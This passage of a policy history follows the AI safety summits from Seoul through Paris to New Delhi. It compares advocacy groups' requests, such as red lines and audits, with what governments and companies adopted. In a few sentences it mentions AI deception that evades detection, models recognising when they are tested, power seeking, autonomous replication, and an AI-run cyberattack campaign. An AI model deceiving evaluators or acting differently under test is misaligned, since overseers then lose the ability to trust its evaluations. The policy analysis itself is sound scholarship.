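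South Korea had its own reasons for hosting. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, presented the meeting as a step towards "becoming a global leader in normative discussions on AI". The original plan, a "mini virtual summit" to review progress, was also more modest than the institute's. Without testimony from a British or Korean official, one can conclude only that the institute could have influenced the interval between summits. Governments soon abandoned that interval anyway, meeting next in Paris, nine months after Seoul, and then in New Delhi a year later.

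### Did it secure China's invitation?

The institute's claim to have influenced China's invitation is weaker, because the British government was leaning that way before the institute wrote to it.

In June 2023 Downing Street described the summit as an opportunity for "like-minded countries", according to The Independent, though a spokesman denied that it was an alliance against China and Russia. Garfinkel and Heim published the views of the GovAI workshop on 10 July, according to a later round-up, *On the UK Summit*. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China, since the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would leave it out. They argued that China would be more likely to accept rules it had helped write, and that export controls on chips would only delay its development of dangerous models. One participant disagreed,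 and Garfinkel and Heim noted that a Chinese delegation might make other countries less willing to attend or speak freely.

By August, governments were disputing whether to invite China. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Britain was "keen to invite China" and that Japan had objected, wanting the G7 to reach its own agreement first. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated the report with approval. On 17 August, The Asia Business Daily cited an anonymous source on an internal debate about the invitation.

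The Future of Life Institute made its request on 10 September. Nine days later the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He said the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Beijing had accepted by 26 October, but Sunak still could not say that day with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to The Independent's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

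The decision could still have been open on 10 September, so the request narrowly passes the test of timing. It fails the other two tests because the argument for inviting China was already circulating, and officials who explained the decision did not mention the institute. At best, the institute reinforced a preference the government already had. GovAI's experts have a better claim to have influenced the decision, since they published their case before the August reports, but nothing shows that ministers acted on it either.

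The institute had also made a less famous request, for attending companies' safety plans in advance. It fits the outcome at least as well, since seven companies published their safety policies on 27 October. Garfinkel and Heim had also suggested in July that the summit could secure shared commitments from AI companies, including policies on how they would scale up their models, so the institute was again not the only possible source of the idea.

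### What groups asked of the Seoul summit

None of the Future of Life Institute's three sets of summit recommendations was for Seoul. The most demanding proposals came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, it asked governments to:

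1. prohibit "long-term planning agents" until developers can prove them safe;
2. treat models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations as high-risk and regulate them accordingly;
3. prohibit the open release of such models;
4. hold summits twice a year, and choose a host to follow France;
5. keep the summits focused on catastrophic risk.

The think tank used "long-term planning agents" to mean AI systems that can devise and carry out complex strategies, with internal goals that their makers cannot see. It argued that current tests could not detect or predict such goals, so developers should not build these systems until they could make them transparent and fully controllable. It did not say how a regulator would distinguish these agents from ordinary software that plans several steps ahead. Any system that schedules deliveries or writes a long computer program does some planning, so most of the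 ban's effect would depend on a definition that governments had yet to write.

The Centre for Future Generations took its compute threshold from the EU's AI Act. The threshold was a tenth of the one in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Standards Policy. The Centre expected governments to lower it as algorithms improved, but also wanted them to raise it if models above it proved safe. It did not explain who would decide whether to raise or lower it.

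GovAI's researchers asked for far less. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues called Bletchley Park "largely a success". They wanted the Seoul summit to make clear why progress was needed, show what governments had done since November, and begin a long-term plan for the series. Part of their concern was keeping governments interested in a series that had only just begun.

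Civil society had less access in Seoul than at Bletchley Park. In *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research charity, reports that civil society had "minimal representation" and that companies sent lawyers instead of chief executives.

Governments adopted none of the think tank's three restrictions. They did agree to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, and ten countries and the European Union supported it in a statement of intent, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The network extended work that Britain and the United States had begun at Bletchley Park. British officials had already planned in November 2023 to help other countries build their own testing capacity.

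### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The most specific result in Seoul was a set of promises by companies, not governments. The sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China (Zhipu.ai), so the promises had a wider geographic reach than the testing plan of the previous November.

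Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. It would assess its models against these thresholds and explain what it would do if a model approached them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a news summary, also describes a separate and looser pledge by fourteen companies to collaborate on safety and international standards. Six of the fourteen had not signed the commitments on thresholds.

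The promise to halt resembles what campaigners had demanded, but the companies kept control of the decisions. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had signed, it would have chosen the threshold for cyberattacks, judged whether its model had crossed it and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. It would have been expected to take advice from outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, but it would not have needed anyone's permission. The signatories had adopted the same arrangement that the Future of Life Institute had criticised in Anthropic's policy seven months earlier.

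The commitments match an earlier proposal more closely. In July 2023 Garfinkel and Heim had listed two promises AI companies could make: to pause development temporarily if tests gave certain results, and to adopt responsible scaling policies. Donelan then chaired a roundtable on such policies at Bletchley Park, where participants wanted companies to have them in place "in months, not years". Anthropic had published one before the summit. The match is distinctive and the proposal came early, but researchers, companies and ministers were all discussing the idea by November, so it can't be credited to a single source. Heim was also one of the twelve experts the Future of Life Institute had recommended to the British hosts.

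Compliance with the first duty, to publish a framework, is fairly easy to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, had joined later, when the number of signatories rose to twenty.

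Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the commitments to fulfil. A company can set thresholds so vague that no model will ever clearly cross them, and it can rewrite the framework later. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether a company would abandon a valuable model, because most of the evidence would be in the company's own test results. The weak marks for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index suggest that outside reviewers were not reassured, but the index covers more than the Seoul commitments, so it cannot be used to count how many companies have broken them.

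### British legislation

The Future of Life Institute had asked Britain to bring forward its own AI legislation, partly to strengthen the country's position as a leader among governments. In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", though he was not replying directly to the institute. He argued that governments should understand the technology before they wrote laws for it, and that the safety institute would provide that understanding.

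A week after the summit, the government told Parliament that "a robust domestic regulatory framework" should underpin the international agreements and promised to respond to its consultation on AI regulation by the end of the year. It published the response in February 2024 without an accompanying bill.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 came closer to the institute's position. In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But the speech did not include an AI bill, and more than two years later the government still had not added one to its announced plans. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

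A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee based its case on severe risks to human rights, so its demand is closer to those of the rights groups at Bletchley Park than to calls to license large training runs.

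## Paris, February 2025: a wide consultation and a smaller place for safety

South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name, and France widened the agenda further. Officials prepared the AI Action Summit in five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mostly under the trust track. France also consulted the public and outside experts on a much larger scale than Britain had, but the people consulted had no share in the summit's decisions.

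### The Future of Life Institute writes twice

The Future of Life Institute sent two sets of recommendations to President Macron and his special envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot. The interim set, *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2024), came out on 26 November, eleven weeks before the summit. The final set, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), came out on 6 February, four days before it.

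Macron had grouped his aims under three headings in May 2024, and the institute used the same headings for its requests. Under "science", it asked governments to share evidence on the severity of global risks, "chiefly loss of control risk". Under "solutions", it asked for a framework for international governance led by the public sector, in a forum that included China. Under "standards", it asked governments to commit to new worldwide safety standards, and reminded the hosts that France had helped create the metric system. Using Macron's headings made the requests look like part of the French plan, although none of the five French tracks was about loss of control.

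The institute suggested that the programme include a session where independent experts would discuss how likely humans were to lose control of AI. It also wanted a live demonstration of a dangerous ability, such as persuading voters during an election. It suggested that safety institutes from two countries, perhaps Japan and Britain, test the same model so participants could compare their methods. It also proposed giving Chinese participants time in the ministerial session to present their work, because other countries knew much less about Chinese research than American research.

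The institute asked France to establish red lines on five risks: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. It said this would write down an "emerging international consensus" among Chinese and Western experts. Scientists from both sides had already signed a statement with the same five headings in Beijing in March 2024. The submission does not define any of the five. Deception would be especially hard to prohibit, because a regulator would first need a test that could detect it even when a model tried to hide it.

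In 2023 the institute had wanted governments to make audits compulsory, but now it only asked the French hosts to "persuade the leading companies" to commit to independent verification. It no longer asked for licences, monitoring of computing power, changes to liability law or a global agency, and it did not explain why. The EU had passed its AI Act in the meantime, and France, which wanted to attract AI companies, was unlikely to propose licences for them.

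Between November and February, the institute kept its requests to the French hosts, including the red lines, and added two about the summit series. It asked governments to hold summits at regular intervals and to give future summits the two tracks proposed in the Oxford memo, one for the leading AI countries and their companies and one for AI in the public interest. It also added the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's group had published in January, to its account of progress since Bletchley Park, and cited Chinese models released that month as further evidence of China's abilities.

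Two tracks would have kept safety on the agenda of a summit series whose hosts kept changing its focus. They would also have excluded most countries from discussions of the most powerful models, much as the Bletchley Park guest list had excluded most unions and rights groups.

The February version came too late to affect the summit's main text. EU member states began a written vote on that text on 5 February and finished at 19:09 on 6 February, the day the institute published, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Governments hardly changed the text after that. Their main change was to drop a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which was in the version circulated on 7 February, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

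The November version is therefore the one to compare with the outcome, although even that came late for some of the preparations. A governance working group met for seven months before the summit. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations.

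### Citizens and experts are consulted

Five organisations ran the official consultation: The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit; Make.org, which runs online consultations; the French National Digital Council, which advises the government; the AI & Society Institute in Paris; and a research centre at Sciences Po, a Paris university. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the organisation Fathom supported the citizens' part, according to Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*.

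From 16 September to 4 November 2024, people could go online to suggest how AI might benefit society and vote on the suggestions. The consultation's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. Make.org's results page puts the number of proposals at 649, with no explanation for the difference.

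The organisers sorted the proposals by their votes. A proposal entered the "consensus zone" if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and the "controversy zone" if fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% against. The organisers set aside proposals that more than 60% of votes opposed or on which more than 40% were neutral. They then removed borderline cases by raising the bar for consensus to 63% in favour. For controversy, they now required fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. A proposal with 62% support would therefore have counted as consensus in the first round and dropped out in the second. Finally, they grouped similar proposals into 15 popular and 9 controversial ideas. The six popular ideas with the most proposals were:

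| Popular idea | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and define its role in society | 34 |
| Limit AI to specific uses and sectors | 27 |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance | 20 |
| Train people in the ethical use of AI | 17 |
| Use AI to safeguard democracies | 13 |
| Strengthen the law on the use of AI | 12 |

This order reflects the number of similar proposals, not how much support they had. The most common idea, with 56 proposals, was to use AI to simplify administrative procedures, but it divided voters. The 14 proposals to stop using AI altogether also divided them.

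Some participants shared the safety campaigners' concerns. The most popular idea included keeping AI under human control to prevent a "potential loss of control". Others wanted regular reports like those on climate change, or an international laboratory to test AI security. But the participants volunteered, so their answers can't show what the French public thought, let alone people in other countries.

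The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers combined the two sets of results into five priorities with specific proposals, including a report card on companies' safety commitments and compulsory efficiency standards for AI models.

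The organisers presented the results on 9 December 2024 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD. Bouverot thanked the participants and welcomed their call to action because the summit was meant to produce action, but she did not commit France to any of the proposals. The organisers had promised to submit the citizens' answers to the summit's working groups. By the December presentation, however, the governance group had been meeting for about five months, and EU states began to approve the summit's text eight weeks later. Governments did not mention the consultation in that text or explain what had become of its proposals.

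The eleven members of the People's Panel at Bletchley Park had no official standing. Citizens in Paris had better access, with an official channel and a reply from the president's envoy, but no more power over the result. They could not find out which of their ideas the working groups had discussed or why officials had rejected the others.

### What governments signed

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit statement, according to the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published. Safety appears in only the second of its six priorities, where "safe" and "secure" are two of seven adjectives for the AI that governments want.

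In a later paragraph on "Trust and Safety", governments commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity", such as false or misleading content. They did not mention loss of control, catastrophic harm, weapons or Bengio's report, although many of them had backed the report. At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

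The statement has more for groups that cared about work and the environment. Governments agreed to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to study how much energy AI uses, and said no earlier summit had discussed AI and energy. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration", a concern of the rights groups in 2023, but none of these measures places an obligation on companies.

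The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. According to Reuters, a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest, and the United States gave no immediate reason. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that the British government later complained that the statement contained too little of practical use about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

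The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, came closer to giving a reason in his speech at the summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules for technology companies. He also promised that AI would make American workers more productive, not replace them.

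Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said countries had refused to sign because of the statement's "appeasing words that lack substance" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). This partly fits the British explanation, but it doesn't fit the American position. A government whose vice-president objected to talk of safety would have been even less likely to sign a text with red lines and independent audits.

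Wildeford noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had also signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Paris statement. The Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. China signed both, but the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, did not sign the Paris statement.

### Where did the public-interest foundation come from?

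The summit's main result for public-interest AI was a new foundation, Current AI. It started with $400 million from the French government, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, other countries, companies and foundations, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

In November the Future of Life Institute had asked France to bring forward "an independent AI Foundation", with a fund for small models trained on good data for specific public-interest uses. On these facts alone, the institute might seem to have got what it asked for within eleven weeks.

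But the idea was already circulating in France. The Artificial Intelligence Commission, which advised the government, had published *Our AI* (2024) in March, eight months before the institute's request. According to the consultation report, the commission had proposed an International AI Fund for public-interest projects. The UN's advisory body on AI also proposed a global fund in September 2024, according to a United Nations document, though mainly to help poorer countries build their own AI.

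The foundation also had an advocate inside the summit preparations. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was France's envoy for public-interest AI and ran the Omidyar body that helped to fund the foundation. Fundraising probably began before the institute wrote, since eleven weeks is very little time to raise $400 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute's phrase "bringing forward" may mean that it knew of a plan and wanted to encourage it.

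The most distinctive part of the institute's request was the fund for small models with specific uses. Current AI instead planned to open up datasets, invest in open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects, according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). It might still fund small models, but its announced aims do not include the fund the institute described. The request came before the launch, but there is little sign that it influenced the outcome.

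Groups that wanted public-interest AI have a stronger claim, because of Tisné's position and the donors' money, but the initiative's details were vague. Governments wrote in the statement that "founding members" had launched a public-interest platform and incubator, almost certainly meaning this initiative. Italy voted for the text but reserved its decision on joining because there were "not enough details about it available to date". Google and Salesforce were core partners of the foundation, although the summit's organisers had warned in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* about progress concentrated in a small circle of private companies. Google's and Salesforce's money made the foundation larger, but may make it harder for the foundation to offer an alternative to them.

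### Requests and results

| Who asked | Request | Result in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Common understanding of loss of control | Not in the statement |
| Future of Life Institute | Five red lines | Nothing |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies commit to independent verification | Nothing in the statement; Current AI lists auditing among its interests |
| Future of Life Institute | Name the next host, perhaps Singapore | India to host |
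| Future of Life Institute | Foundation and fund for small public-interest models | Current AI, planned on different lines |
| Consultation | Scientific panel on AI risks | Renewed support for a panel already agreed at the United Nations |
| Consultation | Report card on companies' commitments, and thresholds for oversight | Governments "note" the commitments |
| Consultation | International task force on disruption to jobs | Network of observatories, and a pledge on AI at work |
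| Consultation | Compulsory efficiency standards, and a ranking of models by sustainability | Energy observatory, and a coalition for sustainable AI |
| Consultation | Shared resources and a global charter for public-interest AI | Current AI, but no charter |

Groups concerned with work, energy and the public interest got institutions to study problems or fund projects. Requests for compulsory standards and oversight failed, both for dangerous models and for electricity. The Centre for Future Generations also asked for common risk thresholds and national AI regulators in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, and governments agreed to neither.

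Companies and others signed a separate pledge on AI at work, which covers the rights of "data enrichment workers", the people who label and check the data used to train AI. Partnership on AI, a civil-society group, said that its guidelines on such work had informed the pledge. This is the group's own account, but it is better evidence than a general claim to have shaped the summit, because it connects a specific document to a specific subject that few summit texts had covered.

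### Disappointment on both sides

The groups that feared catastrophe were the most openly angry. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused Macron of turning "what should have been a pivotal safety summit" into a showcase for French technology companies. Wildeford thought France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the International AI Safety Report, which it had supported. Side events discussed loss of control, but CSIS observed that industry and investors seemed to be attending a different summit from everyone else.

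Rights groups had more to welcome but were still dissatisfied. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they wrote that a "false urgency" about an AI arms race threatened to eclipse the public-interest vision the summit was meant to promote. They thought industry and governments were setting the terms of that race in private conversations elsewhere. At Bletchley Park, the institute had complained that distant catastrophes distracted governments from the public interest, and in Paris it saw competition between countries as the distraction.

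Being admitted to the summit did not satisfy everyone either. Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, argued that such summits "are not designed to affect change" and that organisers should rethink how outsiders take part. According to Caribou's *Where are all the people?*, speakers at a live review of the summit generally agreed that it had done too little on both people and risk. They welcomed Current AI but did not think it was enough. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit Civil Society's Possible Impact* (2025) was more optimistic about the foundations and governments behind Current AI, but qualified this with "we hope".

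The French organisers judged the summit by a different standard. In the press kit they described it as "focused on action", and their priorities included energy, work, creative jobs and access to reliable AI for every country. By that standard, a foundation and several observatories were a success. Trusted AI, which they presented as a continuation of Bletchley Park and Seoul, was one priority among several.

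A survey after the summit found that many civil-society groups still wanted binding rules. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, and its partners asked 44 organisations to rank ten ways of governing AI. The strongest support went to binding red lines for high-risk or uncontrollable systems, compulsory independent audits, crisis-management plans and whistleblower protection. The think tank acknowledged that the sample was small, but the result suggests that support for such rules extended beyond a few groups campaigning about catastrophic risks.

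### Why safety lost ground

President Trump took office three weeks before the summit, which explains the missing American signature well but not the French agenda. In July 2024, four months before the American election, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was already discussing France's wish to resist an American and British emphasis on security. Officials may still have removed wording in January to win over the new administration, but only a comparison with drafts from before the election would show whether they did.

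French industrial policy fits the dates better than a change of position in Washington. The AI Commission's report of March 2024 has a heading on "the worrying weakness of France and Europe" in the AI economy and recommends €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. The commission also called existential risks hypothetical, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which warned that other governments might suspect France of protecting its own AI companies. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report* blamed the commission's membership, complaining that it included no AI safety experts and that industry representatives dominated it. The commission's advice gave the French government good reason to choose a summit about investment and adoption before the US position changed.

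Industrial policy explains less about the observatories, the pledge on work or the public-interest foundation, which were probably influenced by earlier criticism of the summits. Unions and rights groups had complained since October 2023 that the summits ignored workers and existing harms, and the French tracks covered much of what they had said was missing. But France did not adopt the remedies these groups had also asked for, enforceable rights and a real say. Their criticism also gave France a respectable reason to talk less about catastrophe.

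Public First's *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit* puts more weight on forces outside the host's control, arguing that wider trends since Bletchley Park had limited what was possible in Paris. Safety had an even smaller place at the New Delhi summit a year later. India has different companies to promote and different aims for AI, so French industrial policy can't be the only explanation for the decline. But that policy is still the best explanation for why France gave safety so little room at its own summit.

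## New Delhi, February 2026: recommendations for a summit about development

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and its government wanted to discuss how poorer countries could use AI and share the computing power, data and models behind it. It gave the summit three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, one of them on "safe and trusted" AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, told a preparatory event in January 2026 that India would regulate "only when necessary". Little in this agenda helped campaigners who wanted strict rules for the most powerful models.

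### Safety recast as sovereignty

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) came out on 15 February, the day before the summit opened. Its leaders addressed it to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, two of his ministers and the government's scientific adviser, and matched their main aims to the three sutras. The most important requests were:

- national capacity to audit and govern AI systems, wherever their developers are;
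- safety conditions for a shared research facility modelled on CERN;
- support for a network of evaluators in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America);
- a closed briefing for senior officials on AI-run cyberattacks;
- joint use of emerging economies' market power to make foreign AI companies comply with safety demands;
- summits more often than once a year;
- laws against legal personhood for AI.

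In 2023 the institute had stressed that no country could contain the risks of AI alone. It now told governments that safety and "strategic autonomy", a country's freedom to act without depending on a stronger power, were "inseparable". It reasoned that people can misuse AI systems to make biological weapons or manipulate whole populations, which threatens national security. A government that cannot test the systems its citizens use has to rely on safety assessments by foreign institutions. Building the capacity to test them would therefore make the country safer and more independent.

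The argument suited a host that wanted to lead the Global South, but national audits work better against harm from products used in the country than against catastrophes that cross borders, which were the institute's original concern. Suppose a country without large AI companies wants to use a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, in its hospitals. Its own auditors might find that the model gives dangerous medical advice in a local language that Larkfield never tested. The government could then keep the model out of the hospitals until Larkfield fixed it. But if the same model helped someone abroad to design a pathogen, keeping it out of local hospitals would not protect anyone from that pathogen.

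In response, the institute thought emerging economies could jointly demand safety documents and tests before release, and it pointed to India's 900 million consumers as leverage. A company might ignore one small country, but it would find it much harder to give up several large markets. The plan depends on governments being willing to turn AI companies away, but India was courting them. Singh and colleagues counted more than $200 billion in AI investment announced at the summit. India and the United States also agreed a partnership in which both promised rules that put growth ahead of restriction, according to *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group.

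National audits also face the problem that models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as the institute acknowledged in the same document. Established safety institutes already struggle with this, and new ones in poorer countries would probably have fewer staff and less access to the models.

The Future of Life Institute expected the summit to agree a concrete plan for the research facility, which would be publicly funded and run by a group of states. It wanted researchers to build the capacity to evaluate safety before they received computing power or models. It also wanted the Global South to have a share of ownership, and security rules that outsiders could audit, so that the facility did not help dangerous capabilities to spread. These aims partly conflict, because if evaluation has to come first, the countries with the fewest evaluators will wait longest for computing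 power unless someone pays to train their staff.

The request for a closed briefing followed a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic, the attackers used AI for 80–90% of the work and intervened only occasionally. The institute hoped the details would persuade officials that existing safety measures needed more international coordination and enforcement.

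Legal personhood would let an AI system hold rights and duties of its own, as a company can. The institute feared that developers and criminals would use legal personhood to escape responsibility. If Larkfield's model were a legal person, Larkfield might tell the victims of an attack to sue the model, which might have no money to pay them.

Several smaller requests concerned development and labour. The institute advised governments to negotiate payment or technology in return for their countries' linguistic and cultural data. It also asked for research into how AI would affect jobs, because automating work such as call-centre jobs could stop poorer countries from becoming rich. Loss of control, its chief concern in Paris, now appeared near the end of a list of risks that began with deepfakes and fraud.

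These recommendations came too late to change the declaration. Officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, five days before the date on the submission, and governments endorsed it almost word for word. The draft already included the phrase "respecting national sovereignty". The institute may have advised Indian officials privately before then, but the published documents fit a simpler explanation, that it adapted its case to what the host already cared about.

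### Should campaigners go at all?

The AI Now Institute had sent people to the Bletchley Park and Paris summits. A month before the New Delhi summit, it and two partner organisations published an essay questioning whether civil society should take part: "Should we even engage?" (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*).

Their reasons for staying away were mainly about power. The organisers were opaque, consultation was often a formality, and individual governments and companies could sway the agenda. Each summit had reserved its second day for private talks between governments and industry, with very few civil-society participants. Voluntary promises could create an "illusion of progress" while companies carried on as before. Campaigners were also having more success in national politics and in local disputes over data centres, so their time might be better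 spent there than at a summit.

Their reasons for going were mainly about public debate. The Bletchley Park summit had focused on future catastrophe but had also prompted debate about existing harm. The French theme of public-interest AI had given campaigners an opening to propose alternatives to the large companies and press for stronger competition policy. India's talk of "democratising" AI might give them another, and the summit could bring together groups that were campaigning separately on national and local issues.

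The two sets of reasons are compatible, since a summit can be a good place to get an argument into the newspapers although it is a poor place to influence decisions. But the essay's own evidence makes even the press coverage uncertain. Deshmukh and colleagues thought the press remembered Paris for President Macron's boasts about French AI companies. They chose to take part as critics, through a series of essays by advocates and technologists from many countries.

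Deshmukh and colleagues also disagreed with the Future of Life Institute about India's record. The institute praised Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and UPI, its payment system, as foundations on which the country could build AI services for people who lacked them. Deshmukh and colleagues called such systems cautionary tales. They argued that automated welfare decisions had shut people out of benefits with little accountability, and that UPI, which was supposed to challenge the dominance of large technology companies, had come to be dominated by Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe. They thought sovereignty that belonged only to the state was not enough, because communities usually lost out when governments and large companies bargained over technology.

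Rights groups made similar demands in more legal terms. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, Amnesty International wanted enforceable rules to prevent violations and give victims a remedy, and was mainly concerned about predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare. A coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots organisations' recommendations, including transparency duties and independent oversight. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian group, said the event promised "little more than spectacle".

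These groups and the Future of Life Institute all wanted independent scrutiny, but of different parties. The institute wanted governments to examine foreign companies' models. Amnesty was at least as worried about governments' own use of AI. In 2024 it had warned that flawed data and weak human oversight in India's automated welfare systems could deny people essential benefits. A stronger national auditor would help these people only if it were independent enough to investigate its own government, and the institute's submission did not address this.

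### Ninety-two endorsements

Governments endorsed a declaration organised around the seven working groups. Published counts of endorsements differ because the number rose after the summit. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as of 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

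This was far more support than any earlier summit text had received, and the supporters included the United States, China and Russia. But the declaration requires very little, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in it. Governments mostly "take note" of projects, one of the weakest forms of approval in diplomatic language. These projects include a charter on access to AI resources and a library of successful uses of AI. On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks. They wrote nothing about audits, loss of control or human rights, so neither the Future of Life Institute nor Amnesty got its main demands.

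Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued at the summit that AI policy must remain national and local, and that international forums could stifle innovation in the name of safety, the Future of Privacy Forum reported. According to The Asia Group, he also offered American technology to allies as a route to "real AI sovereignty". By this he meant buying American AI without submitting to global rules, which was incompatible with the Future of Life Institute's use of "sovereignty" to mean being able to check foreign AI.

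The outcome closest to the institute's request for national testing capacity was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of evaluation tools, benchmarks and auditing methods that countries could adapt. India would host a small secretariat. According to CPPR, a policy research centre in Kochi, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by the end of February, including Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria, but not the United States. A regulator with few specialists could use it to check a government system for bias without designing its own tests. However, it does not require countries to use the tools or companies to submit models. The Commons was already in the draft of 10 February, so the institute's published submission did not prompt it.

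According to Singh and colleagues, an Indian working group had proposed a testing repository called the "AI Safety Commons". It seems likely that the two are the same project, in which case governments kept the testing tools but dropped "safety" from the name.

### What thirteen companies promised

On 19 February the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies and other developers had signed. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The signatories promised to:

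1. publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, in time for the next summit, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
2. improve the way they test their systems in different languages and cultures, especially those that are poorly represented in AI.

The Asia Group expected the companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI.

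Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) was generous in calling these "a pair of safety commitments". In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risk and to halt development if they could not stay below them. All seven large foreign companies named above had signed those promises, which still applied. The New Delhi commitments contain no threshold and no promise to halt. Multilingual testing can improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But a company could fulfil the testing commitment by checking only whether its model gives useful answers in Tamil or Swahili.

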